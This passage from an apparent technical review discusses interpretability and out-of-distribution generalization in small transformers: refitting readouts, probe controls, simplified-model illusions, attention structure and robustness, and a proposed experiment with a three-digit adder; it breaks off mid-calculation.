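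These signals deteriorate over longer chains, and the models rarely correct their errors. Liang and colleagues also found that models sometimes reach the right answer without representing every intermediate state, because the task allows a shortcut. Accuracy on longer chains therefore does not by itself show that the model repeats a learned rule.

The model also has to run for the right number of passes. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reports that a looped transformer that learned when to stop barely increased its passes on harder problems. Its accuracy at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected fell to chance once the path had eight or more steps. Kohli and colleagues had more success with a fixed stopping rule, which ends the loop only when the output has stopped changing and the model's confidence in it is high.

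## Refitting the output layer to recover hidden information

Correcting one intermediate vector was enough to make a looped model answer two-step questions about unfamiliar entities. An even simpler repair replaces only the readout and leaves all the vectors unchanged. If a new readout gets more answers right than the old one, the last vector contained useful information that the old readout did not use.

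To set up the test, write the model as

f(x) = Wφ(x).

The encoder φ is everything that turns the input x into the last vector, and the readout W is a matrix with one row per possible answer. The researcher freezes φ, discards W, fits a new matrix on labelled examples and compares its accuracy with W's. The new readout is a linear probe that predicts the answer itself.

Suppose a model that tells waterbirds from landbirds produces a final vector with two entries, one for the background (1 for water, −1 for land) and one for the bird (1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird). The readout computes 3 × background + 1 × bird and answers "waterbird" if the result is positive. A waterbird on land gets −3 + 1 = −2, so the model is wrong. Changing the readout weights to 0 and 1 would give a score of 1 and the right answer, with the same encoder.

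A successful refit of the output layer means different things depending on the examples used. If they are the model's own training examples, the original training fitted the output layer badly. If they come from a new range, they also provide information about which features are reliable in that range, which the model could not have learned from its original training.

### The encoder and the readout during grokking

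*Two Speeds of Learning* uses this split to study whether the encoder in a model that groks learns anything while held-out accuracy is still near chance. The researchers trained small transformers and simpler feed-forward networks on modular addition, on combining two rearrangements of five objects, and on the parity of three hidden bits among 40.

Their main measure of the encoder is the critical dimension, roughly the smallest number of random directions onto which the last vectors can be projected with an even chance that a linear readout still separates the answers. A low value means that many readouts would work. Suppose two classes form clouds centred four units apart, each with a standard deviation of 1 along the line between the centres. A readout along that line is 97.7% accurate, whatever the standard deviation perpendicular to it. For a readout at 45° to the line, accuracy is still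 about 98% if the perpendicular standard deviation is 0.1, but only 58% if it is 10.

The critical dimension fell gradually throughout training, which indicates that the encoder was learning before accuracy jumped. Depending on the task and network, about 20% to 80% of the total fall on training examples, and about 5% to 50% of the fall on held-out examples, came before held-out accuracy began to rise. Over the same period, the readout's updates favoured the training examples over the held-out ones. This bias faded as the models grokked and was much smaller in models that learned without a delay.

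So a model with poor held-out accuracy can already have a partly organized representation. But these measures don't show how many held-out examples a new readout would have answered correctly at that stage. The critical dimension on held-out examples is also computed using their correct labels, and a readout fitted only to training examples might not achieve the same separation.

The same kind of refit gave grokked encoders an advantage over encoders that had learned without a delay when the task changed from a + b to a − b. This advantage appeared late in training. It also appeared when the new task was to combine one rearrangement with the reverse of another. The paper calls these results preliminary, and the two groups of models also differed in settings such as the learning rate, which could explain part of the difference.

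For subtraction, the researchers used only pairs with a greater than b, and the result depends on this restriction. The feed-forward network adds the embeddings of a and b before doing anything else, so it produces the same vector for (9, 5) and (5, 9). No readout could get both right, since 9 − 5 is 4 and 5 − 9 is 109 modulo 113. Accuracy on a test with both orders could not exceed 50%.

Refitting can also show that an apparent case of grokking has a different cause. In an earlier experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, test accuracy rose long after training accuracy and ended at about 80%. The researchers reproduced this result with 1,000 training images and initial weights six times their usual size. Before the late rise, the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the model than for a refitted readout, so the model's own readout was overfitting. The refitted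 readout's accuracy was also falling, so the encoder was getting worse. Both problems disappeared with ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images. The researchers note that a support vector machine, a standard older classifier, reaches nearly 98% on MNIST, though such scores usually come from training on far more than 1,000 images.

After an image classifier was trained with some deliberately wrong labels, a linear probe of its last vectors predicted the correct labels more accurately than the classifier itself did, for both training and test images.

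### A secret in a model that gets almost every answer wrong

The difference between what a model has learned and what it outputs can be much larger than this. Saxena and Lauter, in *How do Small Transformer Models Learn Hard Math Tasks?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studied small transformers trained on Learning With Errors, a problem that underlies many encryption schemes meant to resist quantum computers. Each example consists of a list of numbers a and a result

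b = a · s + e mod q,

where s is a secret list that stays the same in every example, e is a small random error and q is a fixed modulus. In the version they studied, s contains only zeros and ones, and most entries are zero. For example, if q = 41, a = (12, 35, 30, 7), s = (1, 0, 1, 0) and e = 1, then b is 12 + 30 + 1 = 43, which is 2 modulo 41.

The models almost never predicted b exactly, but the secret s could still be recovered from them. Noise accounts for part of the low accuracy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, for example, even someone who knew s would guess b exactly only about 13% of the time.

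Earlier papers explain how to recover the secret s from a trained model. *SALSA* (2022) trained a transformer to predict b, fed it specially chosen lists and guessed s from the outputs. It then checked the guess by computing b − a · s for many examples, which leaves only the small errors if the guess is right. *SALSA PICANTE* (2023) describes lists with a single nonzero entry K, for which the correct output is close to K if the secret has a 1 in that place and close to 0 if it has a 0. Reading the secret this way requires a fairly accurate model, so the paper adds a method that relies on the consistency of the outputs and works earlier in training. For example, if changing one entry of a never changes the output, the secret probably has a 0 there, even if every output is wrong.

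Saxena and Lauter used probes and interventions to look for the secret inside the model, and found it in the position embeddings. This makes sense because each entry of the secret s determines whether one position in the input matters. They then added a training penalty on the absolute size of the position embeddings, which pushes unneeded values towards zero. With this penalty, the secret could be read directly from the model's parameters.

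Saxena and Lauter's result shows that a model's exact accuracy can be close to zero even when it has learned the secret s, which is all that is needed to solve the task. Anyone who has s can compute a · s for any a, so the extracted secret generalizes far better than the model it came from. The result is also stronger evidence than an ordinary probe provides, because the extracted secret is checked against examples and a wrong guess would fail.

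The method works because people already know the form of the rule and because the training data determine s. The three-digit adder's training data don't determine what a nonzero thousands digit contributes to a sum, so its weights contain no comparable secret.

### Refitting as a repair

Researchers working on misleading cues in images and text refit a model's output layer to improve it. The best-known example in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) is Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the unusual background for its type, so a model can do well on average by relying mostly on the background.

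The researchers trained each network as usual, discarded its readout and fitted a new one on a small set in which every combination of label and cue was equally common. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination the model handles worst:

| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
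| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On all four tasks, the refitted models beat Group DRO or came within about three points of it. Group DRO adjusts the training of the whole network and requires a group label for every training example, while refitting requires labels only for the small balanced set. Refitting lowered average accuracy on every task because the cues help on the common groups.

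These networks had already trained on large general collections of images or text, which may be where their useful features came from. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without this pretraining, on images with a 0 or a 1 in the top half and something harder to classify in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the model relied on the top half and scored 0% on images where the halves disagreed. A new readout still reached high accuracy if the bottom half was a handwritten digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the halves disagreed in just 1% of the training images, the new readout worked for the photographs too.

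This is the closest parallel to a model that fails completely out of distribution but contains the information it needs. However, the bottom half varied in training and always predicted the label, so training could reward the network for representing it. The adder's thousands digits were always 0 in training, so they predicted nothing.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested whether refitting itself makes models more robust, as some earlier studies had suggested when they found that it helped even without a balanced set. The experiments varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the refit. Refitting gave a significant gain only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. It generally did about as well as training the whole network on data with the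 same balance.

The result partly supports reuse, because an encoder trained on badly balanced data was usually good enough to keep, but the information about which features to trust came from the new examples. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) adds that the method can improve accuracy on the worst group in medical data but remains susceptible to misleading cues. For an adder, the equivalent of a balanced set would be longer sums with their correct answers, so a refit would measure how easily the model adapts, not whether it already generalizes.

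### When the probe does the work

A new readout can also succeed by learning the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe trained to label parts of speech could learn that "walk" is a verb without using anything the model encodes about the word's role in a sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

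selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high score may mostly reflect its own ability to memorize. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy on this task.

The meaning of this comparison depends on which information the control labels leave out. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones, although other results in the study suggested that the probe learned little by itself. Each random label depends only on the word, which the representation normally identifies, so the representation may also help with the control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*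 (2026) controls for a specific shortcut, since its probes could have scored well just by detecting a vector's position in the chain of reasoning. It shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position, and all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

Even information that the probe did not create may play no part in the answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The correct answer is

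⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

where D is the digit's place, counted from 0, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, this is 15. The models got 99.8% of new problems right, and linear probes could read the quotient N/Bᴰ from the vectors at the position of D with an R² of 0.96. It would be easy to conclude that the model calculates the quotient there and sends it to the output.

To test this, the researchers replaced what the output positions read from the position of D with the corresponding values from another problem. If the model passed on the quotient through this route, changing N or B in the other problem should change the answer, but it never did. When only D differed, the model gave the other problem's answer 99.8% of the time. So this route carries the digit's place and not the quotient, though the model might still compute a quotient elsewhere. The probes could also read much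 of the same information from the untrained model, in some cases nearly as well as from the trained one. High probe accuracy may therefore come from the architecture and the input format.

Probes can also fail when the inputs change. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for a writer's language proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance out of distribution, apparently because they had learned cues such as the topic and the language. The information may still be present when a probe fails. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes that predict whether a language model's output is correct also got worse on new kinds of data, but that probes fitted separately to each kind still worked well. The information was still there but arranged differently, and refitting a probe to recover it requires labelled examples of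 the new kind of data.

Some readouts carry over to new conditions. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies language models that mix up which items in a text belong together. When a probe disagreed with a model, the researchers adjusted the model's internal vectors towards the probe's answer, and accuracy rose in all eight models. A frozen probe also detected errors better than the models' own confidence did when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interference changed.

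### What a refit could recover from the adder

For 1349 + 2705, the three-digit adder gives the answer to 349 + 705. If its last vectors for the two problems were exactly equal, then

Wφ(1349, 2705) = Wφ(349, 705)

for every matrix W, and no new readout could tell the problems apart. Someone would have to change an earlier part of the model.

Xu and colleagues found that the output probabilities barely changed with the thousands digits, though they do not report exact equality. Those digits could still affect the adder's last vector in ways that don't show up in the probabilities. The vector has 48 entries and the readout has ten rows, so the vector can change in at least 48 − 10 = 38 independent directions without affecting the probabilities. A new readout could use a difference in one of those directions. Even a small difference would be enough if little else varied in the same direction,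 because the readout could give it a large weight.

The input embeddings contain the missing digits, but this is also true of an untrained adder, so finding them there is not evidence of what the model learned. The model predicts the thousands digit of the answer from a vector at a different position, which the missing digits can reach only through attention.

If a refit at that position did produce correct thousands digits, the new readout might still be doing the addition. Suppose the vector contains the thousands digits A and B as plain numbers, there is no carry, and A + B is at most 9. A linear readout can give each possible answer c the score

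2c(A + B) − c²,

which is highest when c = A + B. For A = 1 and B = 2, the answers 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. The readout needs only fixed weights on A and B and a constant for each c, so it can add the digits even if the adder never did.

A control with random labels might not detect this. A linear readout of A and B would do badly if every pair of thousands digits had a random answer, and the resulting high selectivity would wrongly suggest that the model had done the addition. Fitting the same readout to an untrained adder would be a better control, because attention with random weights also carries some information about earlier digits to later positions.

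## When visible structure does not predict robustness

A refitted readout can be measured by its accuracy on labelled examples, but many claims about structure in small transformers rest on less direct evidence, such as an attention pattern that follows the task or a plot in which inputs with the same answer form clusters. Such patterns are sometimes useful for reuse because they predict which models, or which parts of them, will work outside the training range. But models can also generalize without the expected pattern, and some patterns are artifacts of the analysis method.

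### Two letter models with similar test losses

Two toy transformers learned to continue 24-letter strings in which a random six-letter block appears four times. One model has two layers. The other has one layer, modified to let its attention heads match on the previous letter as well as the current one. Their test losses were similar, at 1.40 for the two-layer model and 1.24 for the one-layer model (lower is better).

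Their weights and attention patterns suggested different rules. The one-layer model seemed to copy the letter six places before the one it was predicting. The two-layer model seemed to go back to the first block and copy from there. In training these rules give the same answer, because all four blocks are identical. But if a string starts with two different blocks, XYZRSTABCDEF, the one-layer model should continue with ABCDEF and the two-layer model with XYZRST. The losses on the next 12 letters were:

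| Continuation | One-layer model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| ABCDEFABCDEF | 0.73 | 6.42 |
| XYZRSTXYZRST | 0.99 | 0.73 |

Each model assigned a higher probability to the predicted continuation than to the other one. A loss of 0.73 corresponds to a typical probability of about 48% per letter, 0.99 to 37%, and 6.42 to 0.2%. The difference was small for the one-layer model, but the two-layer model assigned almost no probability to the other continuation.

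Inspecting the weights also revealed a weakness within the training range. Both models had learned to avoid immediate repeats, which occur only 1 time in 26 when letters are random. On strings with doubled letters, such as AABBCC, both had a loss of 2.31.

In this case, the models' weights predicted a difference that the test loss did not show. But the models were tiny, and researchers often study a simplified version of a model's internals instead of the actual weights. The simplification can remove details that matter on new inputs.

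### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured this loss. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to 10 deep. The models had to predict closing brackets at least ten places after the matching opening bracket. There were four test sets of 20,000 strings:

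| Test set | Contents | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | Training arrangements of opening and closing brackets, with other bracket types | 100% |
| Unseen structure, short | New arrangements, up to 32 tokens | Nearly 100% |
| Unseen structure, long | New arrangements, more than 32 tokens | Nearly 100% |
| Unseen depth | Nesting deeper than in training | About 75% |

The second layer's attention head attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. To simplify it, the researchers collected its query and key vectors on 1,000 training strings and kept only the few directions in which they varied most, much as principal component analysis does. They then ran the model with the reduced vectors. In another version, they replaced each vector with the centre of its nearest cluster.

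With only four of the 32 directions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the full model on seen structures. On unseen structures, its predictions differed considerably from those of the full model, which was still almost perfect. With eight directions, the simplified model did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the full model often succeeded.

The reduced vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lost some information about its exact depth. An attention head with only the coarse information can confuse depth 4 with depth 6. This matters less in short, shallow strings, which have fewer brackets to confuse.

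The comparison on unseen structures does not really separate ID from OOD inputs as defined here. Fifteen pairs of brackets can be arranged in about 9.7 million ways, so a new string from the training distribution almost always has an unseen structure. Friedman and colleagues tested a sample of such strings and got nearly the same results as on the long unseen structures, so the simplified model fails even on typical ID strings. The seen structures are unusually easy, with no string longer than 30 tokens, and a researcher who tested the model only on them would miss this failure. Only the depth test clearly goes outside the training range.

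The researchers also trained four-layer models on Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the prediction agreed with the full model's, using only characters that the full model had predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on the new languages, and the largest drop was for words that had already appeared in the code. Cutting one head, apparently part of an induction circuit, from 64 directions to 16 left agreement on these words at 75% in Java and as low as 61% in another language.

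Some new kinds of input produced no gap. More deeply nested Java code produced none, perhaps because nearby text is often enough to predict the right bracket. On a task of translating commands into actions, new combinations with the verb "jump" produced no gap, and longer commands produced a small one.

Friedman and colleagues tried a different simplification of the bracket model, giving all of the second layer's attention to the highest-scoring token. This raised accuracy on unseen depths slightly above the full model's. The full model sometimes ranked the right bracket first but gave too much weight to others, the same blurring that affects attention on long inputs.

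Reusing only the directions with the most variation could therefore lose the part of the model that handles new inputs. Likewise, the adder's main principal components did not show whether the thousands digit was present.

### Accurate models without the expected pattern

A head that attends to the most recent unmatched bracket works like a stack, the standard data structure for checking brackets. Friedman and colleagues found this pattern in their models, but Wen, Liu and colleagues found in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) that accurate models often lack it. They trained two-layer models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and nesting up to four deep. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy within the training range, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack.

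The attention patterns also varied between random starts. The researchers measured the difference between two models by summing the squared differences between their attention tables on the same input. Over 40 random starts, the average difference was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random tables. When the researchers fixed the first layer to pass on only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24.

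Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer can even solve the task at any length while attending equally to all earlier tokens. Suppose an opening bracket of type i at depth d adds the vector v(i, d), and the matching closing bracket adds −v(i, d). After the string ( [ ] (, the sum is

v(round, 1) + v(square, 2) − v(square, 2) + v(round, 2) = v(round, 1) + v(round, 2).

The closed pair cancels out, leaving only the two open round brackets. A feed-forward network can use the type of the deeper one to predict a round closing bracket. Uniform attention also divides the sum by the length of the string, but a normalization step removes that factor. In practice, models with fixed uniform attention reached more than 99% accuracy.

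The cancellation is also a kind of structure, although an attention plot doesn't show it. Wen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a two-layer model with such a fixed first layer needs this balance to predict optimally at every length. They measured how far trained models departed from the balance and tested them on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Models that departed further from it were less accurate.

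The researchers also used the condition to improve training. They put extra matched pairs in front of a string and penalized the model if its predictions for the original string changed. This reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on long strings. So some internal structure did correlate with robustness, but they found it by working out what the task requires. The improvement also came from a new training objective, so the experiment doesn't test whether parts of a failing model can be reused.

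### A pattern that predicts a rule without producing it

Attention patterns predicted OOD behaviour much better in an experiment by Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. The models had to classify strings of round brackets as valid or invalid, and the training data allowed two rules:

- Equal count: the string has as many opening as closing brackets.
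- Nesting: the counts are equal, and no closing bracket comes before its partner.

Every valid training string satisfied both the counting rule (equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses) and the nesting rule, and every invalid one satisfied neither. The OOD test used only strings such as `)(`, which have equal counts but are not nested. A model that follows the nesting rule rejects them all and scores 100%, while one that follows the counting rule accepts them all and scores 0%.

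The researchers trained 270 models with one to three layers, varying the number of heads, the weight decay and the random seeds. All reached at least 99% accuracy on ID strings. On the OOD strings, 66 models scored exactly 0%, and 61 of these had one layer. Another 28 models scored at least 90%, all with two or three layers.

To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention on ID strings. Define the depth at position j as

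d(j) = opening brackets up to j − closing brackets up to j.

A string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses is correctly nested exactly when its depth, the number of opening minus closing parentheses so far, never becomes negative. In `())(`, the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. The researchers looked for attention heads that, at the end of the string, consistently give positions with negative depth either more or less weight than the others.

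Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule, and differences in architecture do not fully explain this. In every group of two- or three-layer models that had the same number of layers and weight decay but followed a mix of rules, the median model without such a head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of models with one.

The researchers then replaced all attention weights with equal ones. ID accuracy fell by only 0.5% on average, but OOD accuracy changed substantially. It fell in models with heads that always attend to positions with negative depth, and rose in models with "sign-matching" heads, which attend to positions whose depth has the same sign as the depth at the end of the string.

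This may follow from how a sign-matching head is defined. Every OOD string ends at depth zero, so the head attends to positions where the depth is not negative. But the evidence that the string is invalid is at the negative positions, which get more weight when attention is equal across positions.

A head that makes a model follow the nesting rule less well can still be a sign that the model has learned the rule. Suppose the first layer computes the depth at each position and marks negative depths. A second layer can detect these marks by averaging over the whole string, without a special attention pattern. A later head may also come to depend on the depth once it is available. The head's pattern then shows that the model tracks depth, even if the head doesn't help apply the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be side effects of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on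 unfamiliar strings.

However, the evidence that these heads are not the mechanism depends on how the heads are classified. OOD accuracy rose in models whose heads were sign-matching on OOD strings, but when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on ID strings, equal attention tended to lower it for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ID strings attended to negative depths on OOD strings, where they may have helped. Changing all heads at once also makes it hard to isolate the effect of one, although changing them one at a time gave similar, weaker results.

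The prediction was also easier than for most tasks, because the researchers knew the likely rules and had hundreds of trained models to compare. A similar pattern could help someone choose which of several models to start from, but it would not show which part to copy, because moving a sign-matching head to a new model might transfer none of the depth calculation.

### Changing attention structure by measured amounts

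A more direct test is to change the structure in steps and see whether robustness changes with it. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) did this with small vision transformers trained on 100 classes of images. Student models learned to imitate a teacher model's attention, as in the earlier attention-transfer experiments. In those experiments, such students were less robust than models that started from the teacher's weights.

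The students successfully copied the teacher's attention, matching it on average 97 times more closely than a model that inherited all the teacher's weights and then trained further. Robustness here means accuracy on four sets of unusual images, such as sketches, divided by accuracy on ordinary images, so a model that gets 88% of ordinary images and 44% of unusual ones right scores 50%.

When an early-stopping rule ended training, the three students that copied only attention scored 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points below the models with inherited weights. After the full training schedule, the gaps were 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1 points, although the copied attention had hardly changed. Robustness kept rising after accuracy on ordinary images had almost levelled off. At this scale, much of the apparent shortfall therefore came from stopping training too soon.

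To test whether the attention structure affects robustness, Ponnock used a training penalty to lower its redundancy, which is high when different parts of an image attend to the same places. Ponnock tried four penalty strengths, with three random seeds for each. The strongest penalty lowered redundancy by about half the difference between the two kinds of model.

More accurate models also tended to be more robust, so Ponnock compared models with and without the penalty at the same accuracy on ordinary images. One comparison matched each pair at its own accuracy level, and another matched all models at 82.5%. Ponnock set the threshold for a meaningful change at one point in advance.

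| Penalty strength | Change in redundancy | Change in robustness, each pair at its own level | Change in robustness, all at 82.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0025 | −0.29 points | −0.57 points |
| 0.3 | −0.0038 | +0.75 points | +0.82 points |
| 1.0 | −0.0100 | +0.23 points | −0.37 points |
| 3.0 | −0.0247 | −0.03 points | −0.55 points |

The average changes are all below one point and do not grow with the penalty. But the 95% intervals across seeds extend 2.6 to 7.7 points either side of the averages, so an effect of a few points remains possible. Ponnock argues that a steady one-point effect would have appeared as a trend across the four penalty strengths. With three seeds and this much variation, the lack of a trend is only weak evidence against such an effect. The penalty also only lowered redundancy, which moved the students further from the models with inherited weights. Raising redundancy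 might have had an effect.

The result is weak evidence about attention in an adder. Redundancy measures how similar the rows of an attention table are, and an image classifier may tolerate many different patterns. An adder needs one particular digit, and a head that attends one place too far to the left gets the wrong one. The unusual images are also no longer than the ordinary ones, so they don't test generalization to longer inputs. On long sums, changing the attention pattern with Attention Bias Calibration clearly mattered.

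### Abilities that appear and then vanish

Robustness can also fall during training while ID performance keeps improving. He, Doshi and colleagues, in *Learning to grok*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, trained transformers on tasks of the form

z = ax + by mod 29.

The model isn't given a and b, so it has to work them out from up to 32 examples in its input, a process called in-context learning. For example, if a and b are both 6, then x = 4 and y = 21 give 150, which leaves a remainder of 5. An OOD test uses a pair (a, b) that was not in training.

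Models trained on few tasks memorized them and failed on new ones, while models trained on 512 tasks learned to handle new tasks. In six-layer models trained on 256 tasks, out-of-distribution accuracy rose and then fell over 200,000 training steps. He et al. attribute this to competition between a general method and memorization. The four-layer models, which have less capacity to memorize, did not show the decline.

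The general method solves a new problem by scaling a known example. From the example above, a model can solve x = 8, y = 13 because both inputs have doubled modulo 29, so the answer doubles to 10. Four-layer models also learned to combine several examples when no single one was enough. The general method had visible structure in two-layer models that could handle new tasks, where one head's output formed circles arranged around a larger circle. In models trained on fewer tasks, the circles were distorted and the models failed on new tasks.

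Here orderly structure does correlate with OOD ability. But He and colleagues compared models trained on different numbers of tasks, not one model before and after it lost that ability. Their results therefore don't show whether the circles disappear when OOD accuracy drops or remain after the model has stopped relying on them.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar change in models that estimate a hidden linear rule from noisy examples. One method, ridge regression, works for any rule. Another compares the examples with a memorized list of training rules, which is more accurate if the rule is on the list. With an intermediate number of training rules, the models first approached ridge regression and later moved towards the memorized list. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a changing trade-off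 between accuracy and complexity, in which ridge regression is good enough early in training, but the gain in accuracy later justifies the more complex method.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* reported that in-context learning can emerge and then disappear while training loss keeps falling. Someone who wants to reuse a model's structure should therefore test earlier checkpoints on out-of-distribution inputs, because the last checkpoint may have the least useful structure even if its in-distribution accuracy is the highest.

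Earlier abilities may also be partly recoverable. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets* (2026), Li and Sreedhar trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on simple stories. On three of eight tests of sentence structure, accuracy peaked early and then collapsed in all five runs. Accuracy at recognizing the end of a sentence, for example, fell from 74% to 24%. In two further runs, swapping internal vectors between the peak and final checkpoints traced the decline to the first three blocks, with effects of 38 and 23 percentage points.

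If the later layers of the final model can still use the earlier vectors, part of the lost ability is due to the input those layers receive. The evidence is weak because it comes from two runs, and the smaller effect was not clearly distinguishable from noise. The tests also measure knowledge of language rather than performance outside the training range.

Conversely, a model can keep an early shortcut that its ID accuracy does not reveal. In the bracket experiment by Li and colleagues, 12 one-layer models judged OOD strings by their first symbol alone, accepting those that began with an opening bracket. The same models were at least 99% accurate on ID strings, where this shortcut would often fail. Weight decay probably removes unused circuits, and all 12 models were trained without it. Many other one-layer models seemed to use the same shortcut early in training and later drop it.

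### Waves and readable features without learning

Some visible structure can appear without any learned procedure. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on a paper by Shinn, warns that methods such as principal component analysis pick out particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation. For example, smoothness in the data can produce waves and circles in a plot.

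To see why, take the embeddings of the numbers 0 to p − 1, and suppose that the similarity of two embeddings depends only on how far apart the numbers are on a circle. Write this similarity as g(i − j). Principal component analysis looks for patterns that keep their shape when multiplied by the table of similarities, and waves do:

Σⱼ g(i − j) cos(2πkj/p) = G(k) cos(2πki/p),

where G(k) is the sum of g(m) cos(2πkm/p) over all distances m. The sine wave with the same k has the same factor G(k), so the two waves appear as a pair of components. Plotting one against the other puts the numbers on a circle. If similarity falls smoothly with distance, the numbers usually appear in order, even if the embeddings contain nothing except which numbers are close together.

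A circle in a plot is therefore weak evidence that a model adds by rotation. The evidence is much stronger for the modular adder that Nanda and colleagues studied, because interventions showed that the model depends on its circular representations.

Data that change gradually over time can produce the same effect. If a point takes many independent random steps in a space with many dimensions, the first two principal components of its path account for about 61% and 15% of the variance. Plotted against time, they look like half a cosine wave and a full one. Training also moves a model in many small steps, so a smooth curve through its checkpoints need not reflect distinct stages of learning. Carroll and colleagues plotted such curves and note that they need careful interpretation. They also placed the two ideal methods in the same plot and measured OOD loss separately, so their account doesn't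 rest only on the shape of the curves.

Sparse autoencoders, the method that found individual connections in the maze models, can also find readable features in transformers with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores for these features do not separate trained models from random ones.

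A likely reason is that a random transformer still carries information about its input. Each digit has its own random embedding, for example, so an autoencoder could find a feature that is active only for 7s. The feature would be easy to label, but the model would have learned nothing about addition. The evidence for the maze features is stronger, because switching them on sometimes changed the model's path in the predicted way.

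## An experiment to separate reusable structure from surface fit

The three-digit adder answers 1349 + 2705 with 1054, and it is still unclear whether anything inside it would help a model reach 4054. A direct test would teach the adder four-digit sums and compare how many it needs with how many other models need. Several studies have run parts of this test, but no published study seems to have run it with the controls that would show where a saving comes from. A full version, proposed here for the first time, would have to decide between three hypotheses:

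- One digit rule: the adder has a single procedure for adding a column of digits and only lacks a way to apply it to the thousands.
- A table for each place: the adder has separate lookup tables for the units, tens and hundreds, and the thousands would need a new one.
- Generic pretraining: any saving comes from having trained on some structured task, so a task without addition would help as much.

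Here, a rule differs from a set of tables only in whether a fact learned at one digit place, such as 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, is available at another. This definition of a rule is narrower than the one in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which calls a model rule-based if it needs only a finite set of basic facts that a reasonable training set can cover. Three separate digit tables would also meet that definition.

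An experiment by Hu and colleagues comes close to separating reusable structure from surface fit. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, on sums of numbers below 100, but left out every pair in which both numbers were between 40 and 60. When the model wrote out each digit step, it got 42 + 43 right and failed on 47 + 48. Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to the step 4 + 4 + 1, which never occurred in the tens place during training. But 4 + 4 had never occurred there either, because the omitted pairs included every sum with a 4 in both tens places. The model probably learned 4 + 4 from the units place, which suggests some sharing between places. It could not have learned 4 + 4 + 1 there, because nothing carries into the units. A better test would use a step that is missing from one place in training but appears in others.

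### Overlapping windows

The adder can produce correct four-digit sums without any training if someone gives it the numbers in pieces. Each piece is a window of three digits, and the two windows overlap:

- The upper window is 134 + 270 = 404, which gives the thousands digit, 4.
- The lower window is 349 + 705 = 1054, which gives the last three digits, 054.
- Together they make 4054.

A program outside the model only has to cut and join digits. It does no arithmetic, because the upper window includes the hundreds and tens, which are usually enough to determine any carry into the thousands.

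The method fails when a carry starts in the units, which the upper window leaves out, and runs all the way to the thousands. For that to happen, the units must produce a carry (probability 0.45), and the tens digits and the hundreds digits must each sum to 9 (probability 0.1 each). The failure rate is

0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045,

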